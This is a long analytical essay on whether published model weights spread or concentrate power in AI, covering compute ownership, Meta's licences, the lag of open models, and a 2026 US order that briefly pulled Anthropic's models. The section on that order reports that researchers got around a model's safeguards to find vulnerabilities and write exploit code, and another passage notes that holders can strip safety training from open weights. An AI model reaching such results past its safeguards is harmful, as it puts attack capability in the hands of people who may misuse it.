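Some critics think published weights give outsiders too little power, whereas Amodei, Bengio and Hinton fear they can give outsiders too much. Most of these critics favor openness. Their main text is the 2024 *Nature* paper by Widder, Whittaker and West. Whittaker is president of the messaging service Signal, which publishes its own source code, and West helps run the AI Now Institute. The three conclude that openness alone leaves power in AI concentrated, and that companies sometimes use talk of openness in ways that concentrate it further.

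### What openness offers

Widder, Whittaker and West credit open AI with transparency, reusability and extensibility. Outsiders can examine a published model, use it without asking, and train it further for their own purposes. The three writers value these benefits but also describe their limits. People can't tell from the weights how a model will behave once a bank or a hospital relies on it. A startup that reuses a model avoids the cost of training but must still pay to run its product and find customers, often through a large company's cloud. And when outsiders improve a model, its developer can copy their improvements into its own products.

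In an earlier version of the paper, which Wladawsky-Berger (2023) quotes, the three also argued that people project the promises of open-source software onto AI, although developers build the two differently. A programmer can rebuild many open-source programs on a laptop, whereas rebuilding a frontier model takes a data centre, even with complete instructions.

### Data, labour and tools

People who download a model get the result of its training data but not the data. When Meta trained the first Muse Spark, more than 1,000 physicians helped it prepare examples for questions about health, according to *Life After Llama*. Publishing the weights of such a model lets others benefit from the doctors' work, but doesn't enable them to repeat that work for the next model.

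Skilled labour is also expensive. In June 2025 Meta paid $14.3 billion for 49 percent of Scale AI, a company that prepares training data, and then offered researchers pay packages worth hundreds of millions of dollars, which a university can't match. Widder, Whittaker and West also draw attention to the people who label data and rate models' answers, often for low pay, and who gain no influence when a company publishes the resulting model.

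The paper's argument about development tools is less convincing. Many developers build models with PyTorch, which came from Meta, or TensorFlow, which came from Google. Both are free and open source, but the paper argues that they still help their creators because outsiders learn to build things that fit those companies' systems. Zuckerberg told investors much the same about PyTorch in 2023. But OpenAI adopted PyTorch in 2020, and it doesn't seem to have suffered from using a rival's tool. Nvidia's CUDA, which many developers use to program its chips, is a better example because it is proprietary and makes switching to another company's chips harder.

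### Who owns the compute

The critics' best evidence is about compute, and it has become stronger since 2024. The research group Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024. Google alone holds about a quarter of the AI compute sold since 2022, according to Epoch AI's *Who owns the world's compute?*, and about three quarters of Google's share runs on chips it designed. The open-weight models Llama 3.1 and DeepSeek's R1 both came out between early 2024 and the end of 2025. Open weights clearly didn't prevent the five companies' share from growing, though the figures don't show that open weights caused the growth.

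The spending plans in the table come from *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), and the market shares come from *Q2 Cloud Market Passes $143 Billion; Highest Growth Rate in Eight Years* (Synergy Research Group, 2026).

| Company | Planned capital spending, 2026 | Share of the cloud market, second quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $220 billion | 28% |
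| Alphabet (Google) | Up to $205 billion | 15% |
| Microsoft | About $170 billion | 20% |
| Meta | Up to $145 billion | No cloud division |

That comes to as much as $740 billion, and Fitzgerald (2026), in *Follow the CAPEX*, thinks the four will probably spend a trillion dollars in 2027. Not all of it is for AI. Of the $78.7 billion that Amazon spent in the third quarter of 2026, for example, $51.1 billion went to its cloud division. Amazon, Alphabet and Meta all had negative free cash flow that quarter, so even these companies are straining to pay, and a newcomer would find it much harder.

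Some of the AI labs that use the most compute own little of it. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that at the end of 2025, OpenAI was using the equivalent of about 1.7 million Nvidia H100 chips, Google DeepMind 1.6 million, Anthropic 1.2 million and Meta's lab 1 million, all with wide margins of error. OpenAI and Anthropic rented nearly all of their compute from companies such as Microsoft, Amazon and Google.

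Two of the leading developers own very few chips. Amazon and Microsoft own a great many, but Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* judges their labs much less advanced than those of Google and Meta. This complicates the critics' argument, because a company can reach the frontier without owning much compute, and owning a lot isn't enough to get there. But a lab that rents chips depends on their owner, which can raise the price or give its own lab the best ones. A developer that publishes its weights is in the same position, usually with less income to pay the rent.

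Zuckerberg accepts the premise behind this critique when he counts on defenders having more compute than attackers. If more compute gives the police an advantage over a criminal with the same model, it also gives Meta an advantage over someone who downloads Meta's model. He says in Meta's August essay that the planned auction of extra compute will direct that compute to "whatever people collectively find most valuable". But an auction measures value by what people will pay, so a hedge fund could easily outbid a school.

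### Why a company might give a model away

Two products are complements if people use them together, like printers and ink. When one gets cheaper, people usually buy more of the other, so a company that sells ink gains from cheap printers and may even pay to make them cheap. The programmer Joel Spolsky described software companies using this strategy in a 2002 essay, and people in the industry still call it "commoditising your complement". AI models are complements to chips and cloud computing because running a model requires a computer.

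In this invented example, a hundred small firms are considering an AI assistant. None would pay $100 a month for it, but each dollar below that brings in one more customer, so 30 firms buy it at $70. A single cloud company runs the assistant at a cost of $20 per customer. A separate developer owns the model and charges the cloud company another $20 per customer to use it.

| Situation | Model fee | Cloud price | Total price | Customers | Developer's income | Cloud company's profit |
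|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed model, one cloud | $20 | $50 | $70 | 30 | $600 | $900 |
| Free model, one cloud, same cloud price | $0 | $50 | $50 | 50 | $0 | $1,500 |
| Free model, one cloud, most profitable price | $0 | $60 | $60 | 40 | $0 | $1,600 |
| Free model, many competing clouds | $0 | $20 | $20 | 80 | $0 | About $0 |

The cloud company makes the most profit by charging $50 while the developer charges its fee, and $60 once the model is free. Customers then save $10 a month, half of the old fee, and the cloud company takes the other half by raising its price. Its profit rises by $700 a month, so it would be willing to spend nearly that much to produce a free model itself.

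In the last row, competition pushes the price of running the model down to its cost, and customers keep all the savings. How much a free model helps them therefore depends on who can run it. The real cloud market is between one seller and many. Three companies dominate it, but Synergy Research Group also lists several smaller, fast-growing providers, including CoreWeave, Crusoe and Nebius.

Openness could make concentration worse because a developer loses the income from a model when the model is free. A company with another source of income can afford to give away a good model, but a startup that sells only models may go out of business. If enough startups closed, the remaining developers would mostly be companies rich enough to use models to help sell something else.

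### Meta before and after it sold models

Meta fits this account less well than Nvidia or Microsoft, because it has no cloud business to which a free model would bring customers. It mostly sells advertising, which brought in $59.36 billion in a single quarter of 2026, according to PPC Land. PPC Land also found that the word "advertising" never appears in Zuckerberg's August essay. Meta uses AI to choose which posts and adverts to show people, and its automated system for buying adverts was bringing in revenue at a rate of more than $75 billion a year. A model is therefore more an input to Meta's business than a complement to it, but the incentive is similar, because Meta gains if others improve that input or make it cheaper.

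Zuckerberg pointed out in his 2024 letter that Meta's business wasn't selling access to models. Giving Llama away therefore cost Meta few sales, and any sales Llama took from OpenAI or Google weakened a competitor.

Meta first charged businesses for access to a model on 9 July 2026 (Quartz, 2026). Muse Spark 1.1 cost $1.25 per million tokens of input and $4.25 per million of output. Zuckerberg said this was about a quarter of what Anthropic and OpenAI charged for comparable models. Meta sold it only through its own service, not through outside marketplaces such as OpenRouter. De Paola, Treacy and Walters told developers in *Build with Muse Spark, now available on Meta Model API* (2026) that they could keep their OpenAI-compatible software and change only a few settings.

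*Meta Sparks A Price War* points out that Meta can subsidise its models with advertising revenue, an advantage over labs that depend on selling access. So Meta can push down the price of AI with a cheap closed model as well as with a free open one, and a closed model lets it keep the power to cut customers off. The economics of complements explain why a company would want models to be cheap, but not why it would publish the weights if a low price were enough.

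Meta now also has more to lose by publishing model weights. According to Fitzgerald, Meta told investors in October that Muse takes a lot of compute to run, but that it expected to cut the cost more than tenfold within a year. Meta said Muse would be "highly profitable" if efficiency kept improving for a few years after that.

Even so, Meta released Muse Spark Open that same month. Now that Meta sells access to its models, releasing them openly costs it income, though licence terms can recover some of it. Zuckerberg can therefore no longer use his 2024 explanation to reassure people that Meta will keep releasing open models.

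### Less power or equal power

The executives can fairly reply that the critics ask too much of open weights. The executives only have to show that a few companies would have more power if the same models were closed, not that open weights make someone with a downloaded model as powerful as Google.

By that standard, the executives' claims hold up fairly well. Even with a single cloud company, the firms in the example pay $60 instead of $70, and ten more of them can afford the assistant. Coinbase kept its costs flat by switching to Chinese open models. A business with its own copy of a model also wouldn't have lost access to it, as Anthropic's customers did in June. So the claim that openness leaves power exactly where it was is false. Openness takes some power from the model's owner and divides it between the model's users and the companies that own the computers.

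The critics could answer that there are alternatives besides closed models. A government could enforce competition law against the cloud companies, or pay for computers that universities and small firms could use. Open weights don't prevent either, and would make publicly owned computers more useful. But politicians who think open weights have already solved the problem may do neither. Widder, Whittaker and West worry about this because companies invoke openness when they lobby for lighter regulation. The worry is reasonable, but it is hard to know what governments would have done otherwise.

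The critics' claim about compute holds despite the reply. Publishing a model doesn't give anyone a data centre, and the largest owners' share of compute rose while open models were improving. The critics are also right that people who can keep this year's model still depend on a few developers for the next one. Moonshot and DeepSeek show that those developers needn't be American or as rich as Google, but they too need a great deal of compute.

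The claim that free models worsen concentration by driving out independent developers has less support. Epoch AI finds that the revenue and funding of OpenAI and Anthropic have grown rapidly despite competition from free models, letting them add compute faster than the world as a whole. Smaller companies may have suffered more, but a price war between closed models would hurt them too.

The growth of those two labs could also make open models more expensive to run. Epoch thinks most AI compute probably doesn't go to the frontier labs today, which leaves a lot for others to use to run open models, but it says the top labs may take a much larger share within a few years. If they do, and the supply of chips doesn't keep up, they will bid up the price of the computers everyone else needs.

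## What people who hold the weights can do without the developer

When a developer publishes a model's weights, it gives up some of its power over that model to anyone who downloads them. They get almost everything they need to keep using that model, but they still depend on the developer to release the next one.

| Power | Does it pass with the weights? | What the holder still needs |
|---|---|---|
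| Run the model privately | Fully | A computer with enough memory |
| Keep it after the developer withdraws it | Fully | The same computer and a spare copy of the file |
| Change it | Partly | Skill, training examples and extra computing power |
| Host it for other people | Technically yes, legally not always | Many chips, and sometimes the developer's agreement |
| Train a successor | Partly | Data and compute on the scale of an AI lab |
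| Obtain the next version | Not at all | The developer's decision to release it |

### From using a model to replacing it

A clinic that runs Muse Spark Open on its own machines doesn't have to send patients' records to anyone. If it rents the model, it must trust the host with those records. A copy on its own machines will keep working as long as the hardware does. The model won't know about anything that happened after its training, but the clinic can give it new documents to read.

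Changing the model is harder but possible. Meta gave Muse Spark Open extra safety training because the model would have to work without the filters on Meta's own services (Riley, 2026, *Meta releases 816B-parameter Muse Spark Open for coding and agent work*). People who hold the weights can reverse that training or add their own. PyTorch's *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026) describes free tools for fine-tuning the model and for reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results.

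But training a model takes much more memory than running it. A common method keeps about 16 bytes in memory for every parameter it adjusts, or 13 terabytes for all 816 billion. Leaving the weights unchanged and training a small add-on takes much less memory. A law firm could probably teach the model its house style this way, but it would struggle to retrain the whole model.

Companies can build a large business by hosting models that others have published. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) reports that the hosting company Fireworks processes more than 40 trillion tokens a day. That is twice what OpenAI's API handled in late March, though the comparison leaves out OpenAI's own apps. Licences can restrict hosting. Meta, for example, requires large hosts to reach a separate agreement with it.

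Muse Spark Open also shows why releasing weights gives outsiders only part of the power to train a successor. It is a version of Muse Spark 1.2, which has the same base model as its successor, Muse Spark 1.3, so much of the difference between 1.2 and 1.3 must come from further training. Outsiders can attempt further training too, but they don't have Meta's training examples, and few have its compute. They would have to start almost from scratch to build a new base model, and they can't make Meta release its next one. Lambert notes that Meta announced stronger models, called Muse Wonder, days before it released Muse Spark Open, and kept them closed.

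### What it costs to run Muse Spark Open

A compressed version of Muse Spark Open takes up about 408 gigabytes, using 4 bits, or half a byte, for each of its 816 billion parameters. Apple (2026) offers its Mac Studio desktop with up to 512 gigabytes of memory. One machine could just hold the compressed model, with about 100 gigabytes left for the operating system and the text the model is working on. Two linked machines, the setup Meta tested, could hold it with plenty of room to spare, or could hold a more precise version at 8 bits per parameter.

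Muse Spark Open uses about 42 billion parameters for each token, so the computer has to read 21 gigabytes from memory per token. Apple's newest chip reads 1.2 terabytes a second, which allows at most about 57 tokens a second, though real speeds are lower. MacStories' *The Potential of M6 and M5 Ultra for Local AI on macOS* reports that someone ran GLM-5.2, a Zhipu model with 744 billion parameters, at up to 17 tokens a second on an earlier Mac Studio. Apple says its new machine reads memory 50 percent faster, so a reasonable estimate for Muse Spark Open is 25 tokens a second, or about 2.2 million tokens a day if it runs nonstop.

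MacStories guessed that a suitable machine would cost more than $20,000, so two would cost more than $40,000. The price of renting depends on the host, but two models give a rough idea. Meta charged $1.25 per million input tokens and $4.25 per million output tokens for the closed Muse Spark 1.1. Moonshot charges $2 and $10 for Kimi K3.1 Pro, a stronger open-weight model, according to *Kimi K3.1 Pro* by Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models. When it compares prices, Artificial Analysis assumes three input tokens for each output token, and the table uses the same ratio.

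| Rented equivalent of one day's work by the Macs | At Muse Spark 1.1's price | At Kimi K3.1 Pro's price |
|---|---|---|
| 2.16 million tokens of output | $9.18 | $21.60 |
| 6.48 million tokens of input | $8.10 | $12.96 |
| Total per day | $17.28 | $34.56 |
| Time until rent reaches $40,000 | 6.3 years | 3.2 years |

Even this estimate is too favorable to the Macs, because it assumes that they run day and night, process the input instantly and use free electricity. An office that ran them 40 hours a week would take more than 13 years to recover the cost at the higher price. Buying them to save money makes sense for hardly anyone. The reason to buy them is that no one else can read what the office types or turn the model off.

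A small clinic or law firm could reasonably pay $40,000 for that, but most individuals couldn't. Nearly anyone in a rich country could afford to rent, since 10,000 tokens of output would cost between 4 and 10 cents. People can also run smaller models on cheaper hardware. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), a report by the organisation behind the Firefox browser, finds that the best open model for a single graphics chip scores 23 points below the top on Artificial Analysis' main index, and the best for a single server scores 10 points below.

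Speed is a bigger problem for the owner of two Macs. Artificial Analysis used 150 million tokens to test Kimi K3.1 Pro, and the Macs would need more than two months to produce that many. On 1 December, Amazon released Ergo, an open-weight model that anyone can download from Hugging Face. Amazon's cloud service runs Ergo at more than 400 tokens a second. Millward (2026) reports in *AWS Launches Amazon Ergo As Partners See Open-Weight AI Opportunity* that a faster version on Amazon's own chips reaches 2,200. At that speed, a single stream produces as many tokens in a day as the Macs would in almost three months. Few people who download the weights can run them that fast.

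### The American order of June 2026

On 12 June 2026, three days after Anthropic launched Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the US Commerce Department ordered it to cut off every foreign national from both. This was the best test so far of whether open weights protect people from a government. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shared the same underlying model, but Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic offered it only to vetted partners for cyber-defence.

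Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the order covered foreigners in the United States and abroad, including the company's own foreign employees. Anthropic couldn't reliably check its users' nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone, including Americans. It said this meant recalling a product used by hundreds of millions of people. Its other models stayed available.

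The letter didn't explain the government's concern in detail. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), it followed a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code that showed how to exploit one.

On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to more than 100 American companies and federal agencies, according to Bove's *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (2026). The government lifted the order on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned to the public the next day. The order had lasted 18 days, according to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026).

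Fable 5 returned with a stricter filter, which Anthropic said would also block more harmless requests during ordinary programming. Anthropic also promised the government early access to future models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security. So even a short order gave the government some lasting influence over what Anthropic sells. The government had also asked OpenAI to limit its new GPT-5.6 to vetted partners, according to Sobhan (2026) in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*.

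### Would open weights have spared users?

People who were already using open-weight models lost nothing in the June shutdown. Anthropic found in its own tests that Kimi K2.7, one of those models, could identify the same vulnerabilities and write the same demonstration attack as Fable 5. After the order, people could therefore still get at least the ability described in the Amazon report by downloading an open-weight model. Zhipu launched GLM-5.2 the day after the shutdown and, according to The Next Web, cited the order as evidence that no one could rely on American models.

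It is harder to say what would have happened if Anthropic had published Fable 5's weights at launch. Anyone who downloaded them in the first three days could have kept using the model on their own machines. But most people would have paid a hosting company to run it, and the government could have sent similar letters to every American host. Those hosts' customers would then have needed a host in another country.

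The law might also have treated published weights differently. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* doubts that answering a foreigner's questions counts as exporting a model, because the user never sees the weights. It says that giving someone the weights probably does count as releasing technology, but that export rules make an exception for software that is already widely available. The government would therefore have had a stronger case for stopping Anthropic before it published the weights than for controlling them afterwards. If that is right, publishing weights protects users from later controls, but it also gives a government that foresees the danger a reason to act before publication.

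The people who lost Fable 5 could also still use other closed models. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 remained available throughout the shutdown. In late May, Epoch AI's index gave Opus 4.7, the previous version, about 156 points and Kimi K2.6, the best open-weight model, about 152. Most customers therefore probably had a better substitute from Anthropic than from any open-weight developer.

That would change if an order covered all of Anthropic's models, or every closed American model. A foreign hospital with its own copy of Kimi could then carry on with a somewhat weaker model, while a hospital that depended on American services might have none. The executives are right that open weights limit what one government can take away, but in June 2026 the fallback that open weights offered was weaker than the models it would replace.

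### How far behind open models are

A fallback is worth more when it is close to the best closed model. In October 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by three months, or about 7 points on its index of general ability. In May 2026, it estimated that the lag had averaged four months, or 8 points, since January. By September, Mozilla found that the gap had narrowed to 5 points on the same index.

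Open models' lag behind closed ones depends a great deal on the day someone measures it, because it grows by a day every day until someone releases a better open model. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) counts the lag from the date a publicly available closed model first matched an open model's score. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights on 4 November. By 3 December it was 93 days behind, because nobody had released a better open model.

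Raschka also finds that Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 177 days behind on 3 December. A ban on Chinese models would therefore have increased the lag for American customers from about three months to about six.

Artificial Analysis' main index ranks the leading models as of October. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) gives the scores of the four closed models and of K3.1 Pro, whose weights Moonshot published in November.

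| Model | Developer | Weights | Score, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | Closed | 58 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot | Open from 4 November | 55 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Anthropic | Closed | 53 |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | Closed | 53 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Google | Closed | 53 |
| GLM-5.3 | Zhipu | Open | 45 |
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot | Open | 44 |
| Muse Spark Open | Meta | Open | 39 |

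Muse Spark Open was the strongest American open-weight model that month, but it scored 19 points below Opus 5.5. It did better on some skills, and Riley reports that on a test of choosing and using software tools, it beat every rival Meta listed. Kimi K3.1 Pro came within three points of the top. By 4 December it trailed the best closed models by 11 to 12 points, according to EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026). Revisions to the tests may explain some of the wider gap, but newer closed models had also come out by then.

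Open models can be further behind closed ones in particular skills than general scores show. Barry's analysis for Epoch AI, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, compares GLM-5.3 with earlier closed models. Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) reports a similar estimate of four to seven months from the British government's AI institute. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* describes a spatial reasoning test, judging photos of half-built IKEA furniture, on which open models were about seven months behind. FutureSearch cites an American government evaluation that put DeepSeek's V4 Pro eight months behind.

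The gap may be even wider on unfamiliar work. Amazon (2026) tested models on DeepSWE, a public set of programming tasks, and on tasks from its own businesses that it had kept out of Ergo's training. Kimi K3.1 Pro beat Opus 5.5 on the public tasks, 77.9 to 71.3. On Amazon's own software tasks, Opus 5.5 scored 85.3, Ergo 65.4, Kimi K3.1 Pro 58.6 and Muse Spark Open 28.1.

Amazon chose these tasks and also built Ergo, so the tasks may suit Ergo. But that wouldn't explain why Opus 5.5 did so much better than Kimi. Perhaps open-weight developers train more heavily for well-known tests, in which case the usual estimates of the lag are too short. The estimates are probably too short anyway, because they compare only public models and, as Raschka points out, a closed lab may have reached the same score earlier with a model it hadn't released.

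### Who uses open models, and what they pay

Open models have many users despite the lag. On OpenRouter, eight of the ten models that processed the most tokens in August 2026 had open weights, Mozilla reports, and Chinese companies had built seven of them. That month DeepSeek overtook Google, which had received the most text requests of any company for 51 weeks. But OpenRouter attracts developers who like to compare and switch models. Its figures leave out the much larger number of people who use ChatGPT or Gemini directly, and companies that buy straight from OpenAI or Anthropic.

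In Mozilla's survey of developers, 79 percent used open models and 71 percent used closed ones. Half used both, and only 21 percent used closed models alone. Experience with open models should make it easier for developers to leave a closed supplier that treats them badly.

Open models were nevertheless 12 percentage points less likely to reach finished products. Developers complained more about the cost of hardware, security and maintenance than about the models' performance, which only 17 percent called inadequate. They evidently find it easier to get the right to run a model than to get the staff and equipment to run it well.

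Chinese models dominate the OpenRouter list, but Lambert finds that Western open-weight models get far more use than Chinese ones of the same size and performance. The Chinese lead therefore doesn't necessarily mean that customers prefer Chinese suppliers. American companies released few strong open-weight models before October, and if they keep releasing them at the pace of October and December, China's share may well fall.

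The effect on prices is easiest to see for older abilities. Mozilla calculates that the price of the cheapest model at the level of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, fell about sixtyfold in 45 months. Better chips, more efficient models and price competition among closed developers explain some of this. Open weights add competition among hosts, so no developer can charge much more than those hosts for the same level of ability.

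A closed lab can therefore charge a high price mainly for abilities that no open model has yet. If open models are four months behind, the lab has about four months to sell each new ability before customers can get it from an open model. After that, the lab must cut its price or offer something better. This limits the lab's power over the market, but it can still make a great deal of money. Cloutier and colleagues report that Anthropic's revenue was running at more than $65 billion a year by August. They also describe investors' fears that open models would destroy the labs' profit margins.

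The discount shrinks as open models approach the frontier. Willison notes that Kimi K3.1 Pro costs half as much per token as Claude Opus 5.5, but the same as OpenAI's closed GPT-6.1 Sol. K3.1 Pro also used 150 million tokens on Artificial Analysis' tests, against a median of 87 million for comparable models, so a customer pays for more tokens to get the same job done.

Open weights don't prevent prices from rising either. On 16 August, DeepSeek raised its output prices to between 2.3 and 4.6 times their previous level, the first list-price rise by an open-weight developer in Mozilla's data. Its customers could look for another host, but other hosts have to pay for chips too. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that demand for tokens seems to be growing much faster than the capacity to produce them. During a shortage, competition among hosts may only bring prices down to the hosts'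 own costs, which would still be high.

### If a few months are decisive

A four-month lag matters little to someone who wants help with a tax return, but it could matter enormously in the case Zuckerberg describes in his August essay, where a lab's AI starts to improve itself and pulls away from everyone else's. When progress is faster, the same lag means a larger gap in ability.

Mozilla measures the gap between open and closed models by the length, in hours of human work, of the tasks they can complete about half the time. In its data, that length doubles every 5.5 months for closed models, and open models reach the same length 4.4 months later. Closed models can therefore do tasks about 1.74 times as long (2^(4.4/5.5)), so when the best closed model can do a 12-hour task, the best open one can do a task of about seven hours.

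The next table keeps the lag at 4.4 months and speeds up progress.

| Closed models' ability doubles every | Closed models can do tasks |
|---|---|
| 5.5 months | 1.7 times as long |
| 2 months | 4.6 times as long |
| 1 month | 21 times as long |
| 2 weeks | About 760 times as long |

If task length doubled about every 20 days, the gap would reach the hundredfold advantage that Zuckerberg considers. This is only a rough illustration, because task length isn't the same as the intelligence a lab gets out of its compute, which is what he has in mind. By his standard, a lab that gets 1.74 times as much out of its compute as everyone else would need about 36 percent of the world's compute to outweigh all the others combined, which is more than any company has. With a hundredfold advantage, it would need less than 1 percent.

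Open models' present lag behind closed ones doesn't look decisive, but a lag of the same length could become decisive. The lag might also shrink. In Mozilla's data, the length of tasks that open models can complete doubles every 3.9 months, faster than for closed models, and open models would catch up if this continued. This trend seems unlikely to last if a closed lab achieves self-improvement first and keeps the result private.

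Even a very large lead is decisive only if the leader can use it to gain something that lasts after others catch up. A lab might break into its rivals' computers or earn enough to buy most of the next generation of chips. Cybersecurity is a particular worry because a few months of superior hacking could do lasting damage, and open models are further behind there than in most other areas. A hospital with a six-month-old model could fix many security flaws, but it would probably miss the ones that only the newest model can find.

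Other frontier labs would have a better chance of stopping such a leader than people with downloaded models. In October, OpenAI's and Google's best models scored within five points of Anthropic's on the Artificial Analysis index, and all of these models were closed.

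## What Meta's licences keep under Meta's control

Meta's licences restrict some of what people may lawfully do with the model weights they download, although the executives' argument assumes that nobody can dictate how people use a published model. The Llama licences barred the largest companies from using the models without permission, excluded European firms from some versions and required developers to advertise the Llama name. In 2026 Meta dropped nearly all such conditions for one small model and wrote new ones for a large one.

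### The Llama licences, clause by clause

Meta offered the first LLaMA, in February 2023, to researchers only. From Llama 2 onwards it allowed commercial use, under a licence that changed fairly little between versions. The *Llama 3.2 Community License Agreement* (2024), for example, gives people a free, worldwide right to use, copy, change and redistribute the model. They own the modified versions they make, so Meta has no claim to a bank's fine-tuned copy. Meta has replaced Llama 3.1 70B with a newer model on its download page, according to Meta's *Troubleshooting & FAQ*, but anyone who has the old model may still redistribute it.

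Under the best-known condition, companies with more than 700 million monthly users must ask Meta for a licence, which it may grant or refuse "in its sole discretion". Meta counts the users of everything a company and its affiliates offer, even if only one small product would use Llama. It also counts owners of hardware devices, so a phone maker could be over the limit without running any online service.

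The 700-million-user threshold applies only once, to the calendar month before the model's release. For Llama 3.2, released on 25 September 2024, that month was August. A company that passed 700 million users in early 2025 could keep using Llama 3.2 but would have needed Meta's permission to use Llama 4, released that April. Meta therefore can't withdraw a model from a startup because it has grown past the threshold, but it can refuse to license the next model to that startup.

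Apple, Google and Microsoft were well over the limit. OpenAI wasn't, since ChatGPT had only about 200 million weekly users in August 2024. So the clause kept Llama from companies with very large audiences, many of which compete with Meta for people's attention, but not from the leading AI lab of the time.

The Llama 2 and Llama 3 licences also barred people from using the models' output to train other AI models. Meta lifted this ban with Llama 3.1 in July 2024, on the condition that anyone who distributes a model trained this way puts "Llama" at the start of its name. The condition applies however little Llama output is used, so a university distributing a model would have to name it this way even if Llama had written only one percent of the training examples.

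Products that contain Llama must also "prominently display" the words "Built with Llama". Meta says that a mention on the last page of a four-page article wouldn't be prominent enough.

The licence also requires users to follow an acceptable use policy, which prohibits uses such as weapons, military work and the operation of critical infrastructure. In Meta's example, an electricity company in Burlington may not use Llama to help manage the city's grid. This is in some tension with Zuckerberg's claim that open models make vital systems safer. The policy might allow the company to use Llama to find security holes in the grid's software, because that isn't obviously "operation", but a cautious utility would probably ask Meta first.

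Meta considers such requests case by case. In November 2024 it made a large exception to the military ban for American defence agencies and their contractors. Meta decided that the US Army could use its models and the Chinese army could not. There may be good reasons for that, but Konwinski's complaint about Anthropic, that the company assumed the decision was its own to make, also applies to Meta.

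From Llama 3.2 onwards, the policy withheld multimodal models, which can process images as well as text, from people living in the European Union and companies based there. Meta blamed the unpredictability of European regulation. Europeans could still use finished products that contained the models, and a company based elsewhere could let developers in its EU office work on them. Every Llama 4 model was multimodal, so companies based in the EU got no rights to that generation, and its release did nothing to reduce the dependence that Mensch warns about for them.

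Meta can end the licence of anyone who breaks its terms, and that person must delete the model. Meta has no general right to end the licence of someone who complies, which makes Llama much safer to rely on than an API account. But the licence ends if a user sues Meta, or anyone else, claiming that Llama or its outputs infringe the user's rights. A newspaper that had built its archive search on Llama would have to give up the tool to bring such a claim. If other people make claims against Meta because of how a user used the model, the user must cover those claims.

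### Apache for Glimmer, new terms for Spark

In August 2026, Meta released its small model Muse Glimmer under the Apache 2.0 licence (Hugging Face, 2026). Apache 2.0, a standard software licence, lets anyone use the material for any purpose, provided they keep the notices and mark the files they change. The permission is irrevocable, although people who bring certain patent lawsuits lose the patent rights that come with it. Even a company with two billion users can use Glimmer without asking Meta. Meta gave up almost all its legal control over the model, but it probably lost little by doing so because Glimmer is far less capable than frontier models.

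Meta released Muse Spark Open two months later under the new Muse Model License. Meta says the commercial terms still allow "many developers" to use the model for free. According to Riley, this includes developers who adapt it or build it into their own software. Their products must display "Built with Muse Spark Open", and the licence still prohibits military and critical infrastructure uses.

Reports differ about who needs a separate agreement with Meta. Riley writes that it is any company that sells the model as a hosted service and has had more than $20 million in gross revenue over 12 months. Lambert puts the threshold at $20 million a month, across the whole business of a company that deploys the model. The two versions would catch different companies:

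| Company | Riley's version | Lambert's version |
|---|---|---|
| A host with revenue of $30 million a year | Needs an agreement | Free |
| An airline with revenue of $500 million a month that puts the model in its customer app | Free | Needs an agreement |
| A cloud giant that sells access to the model | Needs an agreement | Needs an agreement |
| A large hospital group that uses the model internally | Free | Free |

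Riley's version is probably right. It closely resembles the clause in Moonshot's licence for Kimi K3, and it fits the purpose Lambert gives for such clauses, which is to collect a share of hosts' earnings. The confusion might come from Moonshot's licence for an earlier model, Kimi K2, which used a figure of $20 million a month, but only to decide which products had to display the model's name.

Lambert adds that the terms also cover the model's outputs, so developers can't be sure whether it is safe to train other models on those outputs. That would partly undo the permission Meta had given for such training from Llama 3.1 onwards. It is also hard to reconcile with the defence of distillation in the industry letter Meta had signed less than three months earlier.

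### The Open Source Initiative's test

The Open Source Initiative's 2024 definition of open source AI requires that people be free to use a system for any purpose without asking permission, and to study, change and share it. They must also receive what they need to do this: the weights, the complete code for training and running the system, and enough information about the training data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system.

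In July 2023 the Initiative objected that Llama 2's licence restricted commercial use for some users and prohibited using the model for certain purposes. It repeated in February 2025 that Llama was not open source. The table applies the definition to each of Meta's main terms.

| Term | Does it fit the definition? |
|---|---|
| Permission needed above 700 million users, or for large hosts | No, some people have to ask |
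| Ban on training other models with outputs (Llama 2 and 3) | No, it forbids a purpose |
| Acceptable use policy | No, it forbids many purposes |
| Exclusion of people and companies in the EU | No, it leaves out a group |
| "Built with" label | Probably, since open-source licences may require credit |
| "Llama" at the start of another model's name | Doubtful |
| Deletion after a breach | Yes, open-source licences can also end after a breach |

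Meta has an odd rule that modified versions must include the original model's name, which gives Meta free advertising. The Initiative's older definition for software lets an author require a different name instead, and programmers use that option to avoid blame for other people's changes.

Muse Glimmer's Apache 2.0 licence meets the licensing requirements in the strict definition of open source. But the definition also covers the training code and the description of the data, so the licence alone doesn't make the model open source in that sense.

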